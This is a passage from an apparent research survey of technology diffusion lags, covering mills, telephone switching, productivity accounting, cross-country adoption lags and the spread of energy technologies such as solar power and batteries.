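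Mill buildings show the same learning process. Among 58 mills with known dimensions and founding dates, those built before 1820 ranged from square to very narrow and had as many as seven storeys. Later builders settled on about three storeys, with floors about twice as long as wide. In 1806 the newer mills were 58% more productive than the older ones, even though half of all mills were no more than about three years old. The advantage remains after allowing for newer machinery, but it had vanished by 1840. If the main difficulty had been learning to operate the machines, the older mills should have been ahead. It seems latecomers copied the good designs, while early owners were stuck with buildings they couldn't easily change.

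The need to reorganise clearly held back many cotton mills for decades after they had the machines. It is harder to say whether it delayed the whole industry, because metallurgy improved almost as fast without reorganising, at 2.35% a year compared with 2.42% for cotton. The best evidence for the reorganisation argument is which mills improved, and the average growth rate adds little. The data also come from only two surveys, and most of the economic disruption of the Napoleonic Wars fell between them, but the pattern remains when Juhász and colleagues compare mills within the same region.

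### Old equipment without reorganisation

American flour and lumber mills could switch from water to steam power without reorganising, because both turned a shaft. Even so, steam peaked about 100 years after the transition began, according to *Technological Stickiness* (2024), a presentation by Richard Hornbeck and his co-authors.

For *Gaining Steam* (2025), Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues collected 80,000 census observations of these mills between 1850 and 1880. New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as surviving mills that had used water ten years earlier (29% against 8% at the start of the comparison). The old mills were larger on average, which should have made steam more attractive, but their owners had already paid for dams and channels they couldn't resell.

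The study also compared counties with more and less potential for water power, allowing for differences in terrain, transport and access to coal. Where the potential was one standard deviation lower, steam's share of mills grew by an extra 6.8 percentage points between 1850 and 1860, and total mill revenue grew by about 21% more. In these counties, steam raised local output within a decade. New mills produced most of the gain, while older ones closed.

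The delay continued after the original owners had gone, even though only 2% of the mills operating in 1880 had existed in 1850. Hornbeck and colleagues attribute this to steam's high fixed costs, which often led small new mills to choose water even though steam had lower running costs for each additional unit of output. Some of these mills grew, and their owners then had a dam worth keeping, as the original owners had. Hornbeck and colleagues call this recurring lock-in.

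They estimate that switching cost a mill about two months' revenue, over 90% of it from abandoning the old water equipment. Steam reaches 30% of mills in 1854 in a simulation with no switching costs, and in 1877 if switching is impossible. The 23-year gap is an upper limit on the delay caused by existing mills. In the simulation of what actually happened, steam reaches 30% about halfway between those dates.

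The result depends on steam being expensive to install. In another simulation, a new technology with high fixed costs took 16 years to approach its final share of mills, but one with low fixed costs did so within a year, although switching costs were the same. Hornbeck and colleagues mention cloud computing and large language models as recent technologies that small firms can use without a large initial investment.

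### One job connected to all the others

Automatic telephone switching took almost 90 years to spread across the United States, although it automated only one task. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, opened its first dial exchange in 1919 and replaced its last manual one in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why the change took so long, using company archives and thousands of newspaper pages that they searched for the dates when cities changed to dial.

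In the early 1900s AT&T tested equipment that connected calls automatically and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than human operators. Engineers took more than a decade after that to match the operators' speed and accuracy. The company also had to adapt the rest of its business, because operators timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and handled emergencies. Dialling required new telephones, directories and sometimes buildings. Callers in large cities had always asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only numbers, so AT&T put letters beside the numbers.

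Those problems help explain the first thirty years. For the next sixty, Feigenbaum and Gross give more weight to the size of local markets. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and exceeds a billion with 45,000 subscribers. Automatic switching was therefore worth far more in a large city than in a small town. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of places outside the largest 500.

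To measure the effect on employment, the study compared telephone workers in 2,846 cities between 1910 and 1940. By the end of that period, 261 of the cities had changed to dial. Soon after a city changed, the number of operators fell by nearly half and total telephone employment fell by about 30%, while the number of clerks and mechanics rose. The study doesn't measure productivity directly.

The ninety-year figure overstates the delay. Dial service had reached 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, so most of the benefit probably came long before the last island exchange closed. Some small independent companies used Strowger's switch decades before AT&T did, especially in rural areas where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night. They had fewer existing arrangements to change, which fits the organisational explanation, but their adoption of the switch also shows that the early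 machines were good enough for some uses. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T was slow because it was a regulated monopoly, partly because regulation rewarded investment in equipment and partly because state-run services in Britain and Australia also took more than sixty years.

### When the delay is partly in the statistics

Firms that redesign their work spend money on plans, training and software, and expect a return later. Statisticians count a new machine as investment but mostly leave out new ways of using it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this omission can make productivity growth look too low in a technology's early years and too high later.

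Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. It moves some of them to redesigning the business for three years, and each year a worker spends on the redesign adds a quarter of a unit to output in every later year. The number of workers never changes, so measured TFP rises and falls with the number of goods produced.

| Year | Workers on redesign | Goods produced | Measured TFP | TFP with redesign counted |
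|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 93 | 93 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 105 | 105 | 100 |

In year 2, for example, 92 workers make goods and the four worker-years already spent on the redesign add one unit, for a total of 93. The eight workers on the redesign also produce something valuable, but the statistics don't include it. By year 4 the firm has 20 worker-years of know-how, which add five units a year. Full accounts would treat the know-how as capital and the five units as its return, so TFP would stay at 100 throughout. The official figures instead show a slump followed by a jump of more than 10% in one year. Any real improvement in TFP would be in addition to this.

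The error depends on the timing of the investment. If the know-how wore out and the firm had to keep five workers renewing it, output would be 95 plus 5, and measured TFP would return to 100 because the uncounted investment and the uncounted capital would cancel out.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official figure if it counted the hidden investment associated with computers and software. In the 2018 version of the paper, they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found the largest effects for software. The increase in the gap implies that official figures understated TFP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates, when productivity growth looked weak. It also implies that the later part of the curve, when official figures should overstate growth, had not yet outweighed the earlier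 part.

These numbers depend on a model, because nobody records the investment directly. The calculation must also put a value on reorganisation, which can fail. The owner of a badly designed French mill had spent money on know-how, but much of that know-how was worthless. The J-curve can explain why economists notice some gains late, but not why a mill kept its dam or why a factory had no power line. In those cases the gains themselves were late.

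### Technical and organisational causes

The studies point to five causes of delay. Price counts as a technical cause here because electricity was expensive mainly due to the difficulty of transmitting it.

| Cause | Type | Clearest example | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor early performance | Technical | Telephone switches before 1917 | Some small companies found early switches useful |
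| High price | Technical | Electricity far from hydroelectric plants | Doesn't explain the surge of the 1920s |
| Long-lived old equipment | Technical and financial | Dams at flour and lumber mills | Matters much less if the new technology is cheap to install |
| Reorganisation | Organisational | French cotton mills | Metallurgy grew almost as fast without it |
| Skills | Mostly organisational | Designers of mills and electric factories | Ordinary workers' education seems to have mattered little |

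A shortage of skills, mainly among the people who designed and managed the new workplaces, held back some technologies. Britain had only a handful of millwrights who could build the gearing for early cotton mills. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that mill owners took two generations to work out how to manage and pay factory workers. Fiszbein and colleagues found no sign that industries with more literate workers adopted electricity more heavily. Electrified factories hired relatively more low-skilled workers, though by 1930 they were also hiring more professional and technical staff.

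The sharpest disagreement is over reorganisation. Fiszbein and colleagues consider it a minor obstacle compared with the price of power, while David and Juhász and colleagues treat it as central. Some of the difference comes from what each technology required. Hornbeck and colleagues found that, apart from the abandoned water equipment, switching cost a mill only 1.4% of its annual sales, but they were studying a change that left the work itself untouched. Cheap power could also have set off the reorganisation that David described, because an owner with expensive electricity had little reason to design a new factory for it. On that reading, both sides are partly right about the 1920s, and the existing data can't show how much each factor contributed.

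David expected reorganising around computers to be harder than reorganising around dynamos in at least one respect. A factory's owner has to decide what to build next when the building wears out, but managers can put off replacing a firm's records and procedures indefinitely because these don't wear out in the same way.

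## How long technologies took to spread between and within countries

Most of the factories, mills and telephone exchanges that historians have studied closely were in a few rich countries. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 47 years after its invention. The published version (2010) puts the average at 45 years.

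### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

National statistics rarely record when a country got its first steamship or telephone. They record total tonnage or the number of telephones, often starting years later, so Comin and Hobijn inferred each arrival date from the shape of the growth that followed. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives, then more slowly. A country where use is still rising steeply probably started later than one where it has already flattened out.

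Leaving out their adjustments for national income, the equation is:

*log of use = level + a × t + b × log(t − T)*

Here *t* is the current year and *T* is the year the technology arrived. The adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. The last term adds *b*/(*t* − *T*) to annual growth, which is ten times as much five years after arrival as fifty years after. Comin and Hobijn estimated *a* and *b* from American data and assumed both were the same in every country, but they let the level differ by country.

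Comin and Hobijn estimate that steam and motor ships, which they date from an American patent of 1788, arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The Japanese date is uncertain because the Second World War destroyed nearly all of the country's merchant fleet, and the fitted curve explains only 14% of the variation in tonnage. They had enough data for 1,278 country-technology pairs but discarded about a third of the estimates, mostly because these put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

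Even the estimates they kept aren't literal dates of first use. They date electricity from Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, so the true American lag was zero, but their method gives about 20 years. The lag in their model is the age of the best version of a technology that a country is using. That is a reasonable measure of how far behind the country is, but a poor guide to when it first used the technology.

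The table gives some of the 2008 estimates in years. In the slowest tenth of countries, the lag was at least as long as the figure in the last column.

| Technology | Dated from | Average lag | Lag in the United States | Slowest tenth of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 | 179 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 | 100 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 | 74 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 | 67 |
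| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 34 | 26 | 53 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 15 | 10 | 19 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 | 11 |

The overall average predicts little about any one technology because the standard deviation is 39 years. The average also includes many poor countries that waited a long time. The American lags are more relevant to when a technology will affect GDP in a leading economy, and most of those in the table are 20 years or less.

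Comin and Hobijn also estimated that these lags could explain about a quarter of the income gaps across 123 countries. In their model, each extra year of delay leaves a country about 2% poorer, so one that trails the United States by 30 years would have an income about 45% lower. They assumed that late adoption makes countries poor, but poverty also delays adoption. Lags shrank in Japan, and later in South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, as their economies caught up, which is consistent with causation in either direction.

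### Early arrival and deep use

A country can get a technology early and still not use much of it. Comin and Hobijn estimate that the car arrived in the United States in about 1900 and in Japan only 15 years later. But in the 1990s Japan had only slightly more cars per person than the United States had in the 1930s (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016, *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*). By that measure Japan was about 60 years behind. Yet it was one of the world's richest countries by then, so using less of a single technology doesn't necessarily hold back income.

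The same distinction applies within a country. In 2009, about 90% of new cars sold in Brazil could run on either petrol or ethanol. Grubler and colleagues report that a year later these cars made up only 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. Any of the three figures could serve as a measure of the technology's adoption.

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated when 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and, separately, the depth of their adoption, which they call intensity of use. Technologies arrived an average of 42 years after they were invented. Comin and Mestieri measured intensity by comparing the levels of countries' diffusion curves after adjusting for income and arrival date. The average country used a technology 47% as intensively as a group of 17 rich "Western" countries,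 which includes Japan.

They found that the gap in adoption lags between Western and other countries had narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use had widened. For a technology invented in 1820, their trend lines imply a lag of 37 years in the West and 79 years elsewhere. For one invented in 1983, the lags are 11 and 14 years. Over the same period, intensity of use outside the West fell from 55% of the Western level to about 24%. The trend in intensity is loose, since the year of invention explains only 11% of the variation among non-Western countries.

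*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, an earlier paper by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4% a year. That figure includes the part of the gap that exists only because some countries started late, which closes with time. Comin and Mestieri measured the part that remains, so the two findings need not conflict.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data and found that the gap in intensity had begun to narrow for technologies invented after 1990. The only such technologies in their sample are second-, third- and fourth-generation mobile networks, which are measured by how many people they cover. This measure counts someone without a phone the same as someone who works online all day, so it is weak evidence that poorer countries are catching up in actual use.

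Comin and Mestieri argue that the gap in intensity did far more than late arrival to make incomes diverge in the twentieth century. Average income in the West was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. A growth model using their estimates reproduced about 75% of this increase. When they held intensity at its pre-industrial level, late arrival still widened the income gap in the nineteenth century, but by 2000 the gap had almost returned to its 1820 level.

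Their simulation also shows how slowly invention can affect growth. They assumed that technological progress suddenly sped up in 1765, from a pace that would sustain growth of 0.2% a year to one that would sustain 2%. Western growth in the model barely changed until about 1830 and didn't reach 2% until 1900. Part of the delay came from adoption lags, and the rest arose because new technologies took time to make up a significant share of output, as steam did in Crafts's accounts. The simulation probably overstates the delay, since it puts Western growth at 0.80% a year between 1820 and 1913, when the actual figure was 1.21%.

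### Whether newer technologies spread faster

In Comin and Hobijn's data, the average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. The trend was about as steep before 1950 as after it, so digital technology can't be the whole explanation. The trend also can't continue for long. At that rate, the average lag, which was eight years for the internet, would reach zero for technologies invented around 2002.

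Part of the acceleration comes from how the data were selected. The figures stop in 2003, and the sample includes only countries with more than ten annual observations of a technology. A country that first went online after about 1993 therefore couldn't be in the internet sample, which rules out lags much longer than ten years. For computers and mobile phones the limit is about twenty years, and hardly any estimates exceed these limits. The excluded countries were probably poorer on average, so leaving them out may also exaggerate how far lags in rich and poor countries have converged. Selection can't explain the whole trend, though. Only 60 of the 166 countries had usable internet data, but even if the other 106 had each taken 20 years, the average lag would be about 16 years, still far below the telephone's 54.

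The measured lags also depend on the start date chosen. Gizmodo's *No, Tech Adoption Is Not Speeding Up* criticised a Vox chart that counted the years from each technology's invention until a quarter of people used it. Comin and Hobijn date the internet from 1983, when its present communication protocol was introduced. Starting in 1969, with the first connections on its forerunner ARPANET, would add 14 years to every lag for the internet.

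A more serious objection is that the recent technologies differ in kind from the older ones. Tablet computers went from almost no users to 50% adoption in about five years, but modern devices need less new infrastructure than older technologies that depended on pipes, cables and power grids (World Economic Forum, 2018). The first people to buy mobile phones could call anyone with a landline, whereas the first telephone subscribers had hardly anyone to call. An earlier study by Comin and Hobijn found that a country's use of predecessor technologies was among the main influences on how fast it adopted new ones, along with education, type of government and openness to trade.

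Grubler and colleagues compared changes to American and Soviet transport that required different amounts of new infrastructure. They measured how long each change took to go from 10% to 90% complete.

| Change | United States (years) | Russia and the Soviet Union (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing steam locomotives on existing railways | 12 | 13 |
| Upgrading existing track | 26 | 27 |
| Building the first railway network | 54 | 37 |
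| Building all transport networks | 80 | 80 |

The timings are similar despite the very different economic systems. A smartphone app, like the new locomotive, mostly uses infrastructure that already exists, while electricity in 1882, like the first railway network, mostly needed new infrastructure. Comparing how quickly the app and electricity spread is therefore weak evidence of whether diffusion in general has accelerated.

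Personal computers are a useful test because they were unfamiliar and hard to use when they first went on sale. *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024), an essay on American household data, reports that computers took 15 years to go from 25% to 75% of homes, compared with six years for radio and five for television. This is compatible with Comin and Hobijn's table, where computers have a short lag because they reached almost every country quickly. The table doesn't measure how fast they then spread within each country. The essay argues that adoption is slow at the start of each wave of technology and speeds up once the supporting systems are in place, so people looking back over a single wave mistake that speed-up for a permanent acceleration.

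The evidence for faster diffusion is good for digital products that run on existing networks, but poor for machinery that needs its own network or has to displace equipment that still works. Solar power, which Fink and colleagues date from 1954, has an average lag of 56 years in their estimates, longer than the telephone's 51. AI belongs with the digital products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows it spreading faster among American adults than the personal computer or the internet did the same number of years after introduction, and Anthropic (2025) attributes its speed partly to existing digital infrastructure.

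### Use without productivity, and technologies that failed

Adoption figures count machines, users or the volume of a service, not productivity, so the most and least productive French cotton mills of 1806 would all count as adopters. Fast adoption also doesn't show that a technology is economically important. About a third of American households owned an electric carving knife within seven years of its invention, according to *The Illusion of Acceleration*. The electric blender took three times as long to reach that share, but is now in far more kitchens.

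The samples also include only technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a database of 104, keeping major ones with good coverage of both rich and poor countries. They assumed these were representative of everything invented over two centuries, because no broader data existed. An invention that never found a market has no adoption lag to include in the average. The 45-year figure therefore describes only technologies that spread, and it can't be used to estimate the chance that fusion will.

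## Energy technologies from first prototype to wide use

New ways of generating electricity have usually taken longer to spread than consumer goods, even with a grid already in place to carry the power. Gross and colleagues timed 13 technologies from invention to wide use, defined as 20% of each technology's own peak. The median was 32 years overall, 27 years for the nine consumer and end-use products, such as mobile phones and light bulbs, and 43 years for the four generating technologies. Flat-screen televisions were the quickest at 20 years, and the car was the slowest at 69.

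The car's figure of 69 years is largely due to how wide use is defined. American households had 258 million vehicles in 2014, so the threshold was about 52 million, which they didn't reach until the 1950s. Cars were common long before then, but population and incomes kept growing, which raised the eventual peak. The 24 years for LED bulbs is too short, because it ends in 2016, when they were only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that LED bulbs had not yet reached wide use. Since the median depends only on the middle of the list, neither problem is likely to change it much.

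Gross and colleagues offer possible reasons why generating technologies take so long to reach wide use, but no firm explanation. Power stations last for decades, so owners replace them slowly, and manufacturers need time to work up from small units to large ones. Electricity from a new source also does nothing new for its users, whereas people buy a new phone for what it can do.

### Nuclear, wind, gas and solar

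Gross and colleagues followed each generating technology in one country that adopted it early. The gas plants are combined-cycle plants, which burn gas in one turbine and use its waste heat to make steam for another.

| Technology | Invention | First commercial supply to the grid | 20% of peak capacity | Years before market | Years after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 | 21 | 39 |
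| Wind, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Gas turbines, Britain | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| Solar, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 18 | 55 |

Physicists had established the principle of nuclear fission by 1939. France started a pre-commercial reactor in 1956 and its first commercial reactors in 1959. Its nuclear capacity rose from 8.6 gigawatts in 1979 to 15 in 1980, which took it past the threshold, and peaked at 63 gigawatts in 1999.

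The Danish engineer Johannes Juul finished a 200-kilowatt wind turbine at Gedser in 1957. It had three blades facing into the wind, the layout that manufacturers returned to during the oil crises of the 1970s. NASA refurbished the turbine in 1975 to collect measurements for the American wind programme. Denmark's first commercial turbine, installed in 1979, produced only 30 kilowatts, so turbines can't have grown steadily over the 22 years between the two. Much of the delay was probably because there was little need for wind power while oil was cheap.

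Solar cells had paying customers during the long period before they supplied the grid. The International Energy Agency's *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario* (2020) lists satellites, wristwatches, pocket calculators, lighthouses and electric fences among the early uses. Buyers needed small amounts of power in places that were hard to supply, and would pay a high price for it. Even the German programme that opened the grid market was small. Between 1991 and 1995 it supported about 2,100 rooftop installations with a combined capacity of 5.3 megawatts, and grants covered 70% of the cost.

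In 1949 General Electric installed a small gas turbine alongside a steam plant ten times its size. By 1970 manufacturers were selling plants of more than 100 megawatts that combined gas and steam turbines. The gas turbine produced most of the power, and efficiency was starting to exceed 40%. European rules restricted the use of natural gas in power stations from 1975 to 1990. Britain's first combined-cycle plant began operating in 1991, and by 1995 the country had about 8.5 gigawatts of such capacity, a quarter of its eventual peak.

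Excluding the 15-year moratorium would cut the gas turbine's total to 31 years and the median for all four technologies from 43 years to 39.5. There is a case for including the moratorium, since regulation does cause delay. But a government can lift a ban in a day, and the 43-year median is not just the time engineers needed.

### The formative phase

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measured the formative phase, the period of trials and small markets before a technology starts to grow fast. They counted from when a manufacturer first produced the technology repeatedly, instead of as a one-off, to when 2.5% of potential users had adopted it. The phase averaged 22 years across 16 energy technologies, ranging from 4 years for fluid catalytic cracking, a method of refining oil, to 85 years for the stationary steam engine.

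The 22-year average excludes the time between the prototype and the first series of products. When Bento and Wilson used the earliest plausible start and the latest plausible end for each technology, the average rose to 75 years. Wind power's formative phase is 15 years on their preferred measure and 115 on the longest one, because inventors were building wind turbines in the 1880s. Apart from the very long phase for early steam engines, Bento and Wilson found no clear trend toward shorter phases among newer technologies.

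They then tested which characteristics were associated with a short formative phase. A "ready substitute" is a technology that fits existing infrastructure and habits, as wind turbines did when connected to the grid.

| Comparison | Average phase, first group (years) | Average phase, second group (years) | Passed their test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready substitutes / not ready | 17 | 31 | Yes |
| Units below 1 megawatt / above | 24 | 22 | No |
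| Low initial cost / high | 25 | 42 | No |
| End-use technologies / energy supply | 20 | 25 | No |
| Unit size grew little / grew more than fivefold | 24 | 13 | Yes, but they expected the reverse |
| Non-environmental / environmental | 15 | 24 | Yes |

The samples were very small, so Bento and Wilson used a lenient 80% confidence level. They made ten comparisons, and at that level at least two would be expected to appear significant by chance. They also used their own judgement to sort technologies into ready and non-ready substitutes, and they call the results indicative.

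Their main finding, about substitutes, depends heavily on the steam engine, one of only six technologies in the non-ready group. Without its 85 years, the group's average falls from 31 years to about 20, and the gap with ready substitutes shrinks from 14 years to about three. These 16 cases are therefore weak evidence that technologies spread sooner when they fit what already exists. The idea is still plausible, and Gross and colleagues found a difference in the same direction among consumer products (27 years for replacements against 35.5 for entirely new ones).

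The lack of any effect from unit size is also hard to interpret, because the Second World War may have shortened the phases of some large technologies. Catalytic cracking (4 years), jet aircraft (7 years) and nuclear power (13 years) were three of the largest technologies and had some of the shortest phases. All three benefited from the war, when military buyers cared little about price and firms shared their inventions.

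The IEA argues that small, modular technologies move faster from prototype to wide use because engineers can build and test many small prototypes, factories can mass-produce the result, and a new generation can reach the market every few years. Its evidence is mainly about costs. Each time the world's cumulative capacity doubled, the price of solar panels fell by 24% and the price of lithium-ion batteries by about 20%. By contrast, the cost of French nuclear plants at times rose as the country built more of them, partly because supply chains were hard to standardise from one project to the next.

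The agency's range of 18 to more than 100 years from prototype to 1% of a market comes from projections for young technologies, such as long-haul electric trucks and carbon capture. Axios explains that the projections assume the world immediately sets out to reach net-zero emissions by 2070, and that the shortages of money and political instability that held up earlier technologies don't recur. Under current policies the agency would expect longer waits, even for the technologies projected to take more than 100 years.

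The IEA, citing Gross and colleagues, reports that past technologies took 20 to almost 70 years to reach 1% of a national market. Gross and colleagues used a different threshold, so the range is better read as the time to reach 20% of a technology's peak.

The agency assumes that large plants built to suit each site, a category that would include fusion, take six to eight years to go from the first large prototype to a full-scale demonstration. The first commercial plant follows seven to ten years later, for a total of 13 to 18 years in a scenario designed to be favourable. The agency adds that investors and regulators may want to see as many as five full-scale demonstrations run for five to ten years each.

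### Can energy transitions be fast?

Some researchers think these long timelines are misleading. Sovacool (2016), in *The history and politics of energy transitions*, lists ten cases in which a technology or fuel went from 1% to 25% of its market in 16 years or less, though one of them, the end of coal power in Ontario, was a decline. Indonesia moved most of its households from kerosene to gas stoves in about three years by giving each one a free stove and gas cylinder while cutting the kerosene subsidy. Improved cookstoves took eight years to reach a quarter of the market in China, and nuclear power took 11 years to reach that share in France.

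The ten transitions affected almost a billion people, more than four fifths of them through the two stove programmes. Stoves are cheap, and a household can replace one in an afternoon.

The geographer Vaclav Smil has argued the opposing view for years, that all energy transitions take decades. Sovacool reports Smil's figures that coal took 103 years to reach 5% of American energy use and another 26 to reach 25%. Roger Fouquet, in *Historical energy transitions*, found that the fastest transition within a single sector took 30 years.

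Sovacool's *How long will it take?* made an earlier version of the case for fast transitions. In their reply, Grubler and colleagues object, among other things, to measuring the spread of a technology, such as Brazil's flexible-fuel cars, by new sales instead of by everything in use. When regulators required catalytic converters, every new American car had one within a year, but the converters took ten years to reach 80% of cars on the road.

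They also object to measuring growth only up to 25% of the market, when historians of energy usually measure up to 50%, and say this halves the measured time. On the S-shaped curve they use, however, growth from 1% to 25% takes about three quarters as long as growth from 1% to 50%, not half as long, because much of the time passes while the share is still tiny. French nuclear power's 11 years would become about 14, not 22. The comparable fast cases would range from about 4 to 21 years, still well below the 47 to 69 years that Grubler and colleagues cite for the larger transitions in western Europe.

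Their stronger argument is that most of the fast cases replaced one device or fuel with another that people had already proved elsewhere, and needed little new infrastructure. Denmark expanded combined heat and power, in which power stations also supply heat to buildings, within a few years, but it already had the pipes for district heating. Several of the markets were small, and most of the switches offered users an obvious benefit, such as a cleaner kitchen or a lower bill. In slow transitions, many technologies and institutions change together. *Lessons from the History of Technology and Global Change* (Wilson and Grubler, 2011) dates the rise of coal and steam from the late eighteenth century to the 1920s, well over a century.

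French nuclear power is the hardest of Sovacool's cases to dismiss this way, because reactors are among the most complex energy technologies and France is a large country. Grubler and colleagues credit the fast expansion to well-coordinated public policy. The expansion also came late in the technology's development. By 1974, when Sovacool starts measuring, France had been running commercial reactors for 15 years. The new reactors used the light-water design, which Bento and Wilson consider dominant in the industry from 1970, and France could connect them to an existing grid.

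None of that guaranteed success. The United States had the same technology and at least as much experience, but nuclear power took 38 years to reach 20% of US electricity. France's example shows that a determined government can greatly shorten the building stage, even for complex plants. It gives no evidence that the stage before that can be shortened, and the whole process took 39 years from 1941.

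Britain's gas turbines fit the reply from Grubler and colleagues better. They went from nothing to wide use in the five years after the moratorium ended. None of the other 12 technologies in the sample spread as quickly after reaching the market. But manufacturers had been selling large combined-cycle plants abroad for two decades, and British electricity companies could buy a finished product just as the government was opening the electricity market to competition. Britain had also already switched from coal-based town gas to natural gas. It's impossible to know whether Britain could have built the plants as quickly in 1975, when the machines were less developed.

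Late adopters often benefit from other countries' efforts, so a fast transition in one country can depend on decades of earlier work elsewhere. Germany took about 20 years to get 1% of its electricity from solar panels, reaching that share in 2008. The Philippines took about ten years, reaching it in 2015.

Sovacool concludes that both sides are partly right, and that a transition's apparent speed often depends on what is counted and the starting date. The disagreement matters most for a technology still in development. The fast cases are a reasonable guide to how quickly a country can install a technology that is already on the market, but a poor guide to when a new one will become available.

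### Solar growth past 1% of world energy

In 2009 Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh, two researchers at Shell, proposed that new energy sources stop growing exponentially early on. According to Gross and colleagues' summary, they found that new sources grew by about 25% a year in their first decades, or nearly tenfold per decade. Once a source supplied roughly 1% of the world's energy, it grew by a steady amount each year. Exponential growth has to end at some point, because a source at 1% that kept growing by 25% a year would match the world's entire present energy supply in about 21 years. Later researchers have built a model of fusion deployment on Kramer and Haigh's rule.

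Solar power has now reached the point where the rule predicts a slowdown. Its 2025 output of 2,778 terawatt-hours equals 10 exajoules. *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (Evans and Nam, 2026) gives total energy supply that year as just over 600 exajoules, so solar's share was about 1.7%. In 2022 it was about 0.8%, so solar passed 1% in 2023 or 2024.

Growth in solar power has not slowed. Ember reports that solar output grew by 30% in 2025, its fastest rate in eight years, and that it has been doubling roughly every three years. The annual increase averaged roughly 400 terawatt-hours in 2023 and 2024 and reached 636 in 2025, whereas under linear growth it would have stayed about the same. The 2025 increase is more than France's nuclear plants could have produced in a year running nonstop when their total capacity was at its peak.

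Solar power has been past the threshold for only a year or two, which is a short test, but a different accounting method makes it longer. Evans and Nam explain that the usual energy statistics count all the heat in coal, oil and gas, most of which is wasted, but only the electricity from a solar panel. Until 2024, the data they use credited solar with the fossil fuel needed to generate the same electricity. Assuming a power station that is 40% efficient, this multiplies solar's contribution by two and a half. Solar would then have passed 1% in about 2019 and kept growing exponentially for about six more years. So far, solar is an exception to Kramer and Haigh's rule under both methods, and a clear one under the earlier method.

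Lithium-ion batteries are growing faster still from a smaller base. Ember estimates that the world installed 250 gigawatt-hours of battery storage in 2025, 46% more than in 2024. It also estimates that costs fell by 20% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, a total drop of more than half. Batteries let grid operators use midday solar power in the evening, which removes one limit on solar's growth. The batteries installed in 2025 could shift 14% of that year's additional solar output to other hours. If they charged and discharged fully every day, they would deliver about 0.3% of world electricity demand, based on Argus Media's demand figure.

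Solar cells and lithium-ion batteries also had long early phases. About seventy years passed between Bell Labs' silicon cell and the year solar reached 1% of world energy by the usual count. Researchers developed the key electrode for the lithium-ion battery in 1979, and Sony sold the first commercial one in 1991. For years the batteries were used mainly in video cameras, phones and laptops, and electric vehicles became their largest market only in 2015. Adoption looks very fast if measured from that year, but this leaves out the 36 years after the electrode was developed.

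Solar and batteries therefore fit the older pattern in how long they took to become useful on a large scale, but solar's fast growth has lasted longer than that pattern would suggest. The most likely explanation is the one the IEA gives for small units. Factories make panels and battery cells by the million, each expansion of production lowers the price, and the lower price attracts new buyers. That explanation would not apply to a power source that engineers have to build as a few very large plants.

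Solar's growth has yet to transform the energy system. According to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources in 2025*, solar accounted for more than a quarter of the increase in world energy supply that year, the first time a modern renewable source had contributed the most. But electricity demand also grew, and generation from fossil fuels fell by only 0.2%. Fossil fuels still made up 86% of total energy supply, though the usual accounting inflates that share. An energy source can even lose share while it grows, as hydropower did in the United States. Its capacity tripled between 1949 and 1964, but its share of electricity halved because other sources grew faster.

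### The technologies missing from the samples

Like the international adoption lags, these averages come only from technologies that succeeded. Gross and colleagues chose technologies that had spread in at least some markets, partly because those had good data. Bento and Wilson included only technologies that had completed their formative phase, and suggest studying the failures. The IEA notes that many energy projects have failed or stalled, including some that lost their purpose when the oil shortage they were meant to solve ended.

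Nobody knows what proportion of prototypes fail, but suppose that out of 26, 13 spread at the speeds Gross and colleagues measured and 13 never spread. The median time to wide use among the successes would still be 32 years, but only 7 of the 26 prototypes, about a quarter, would be in wide use 32 years after invention.

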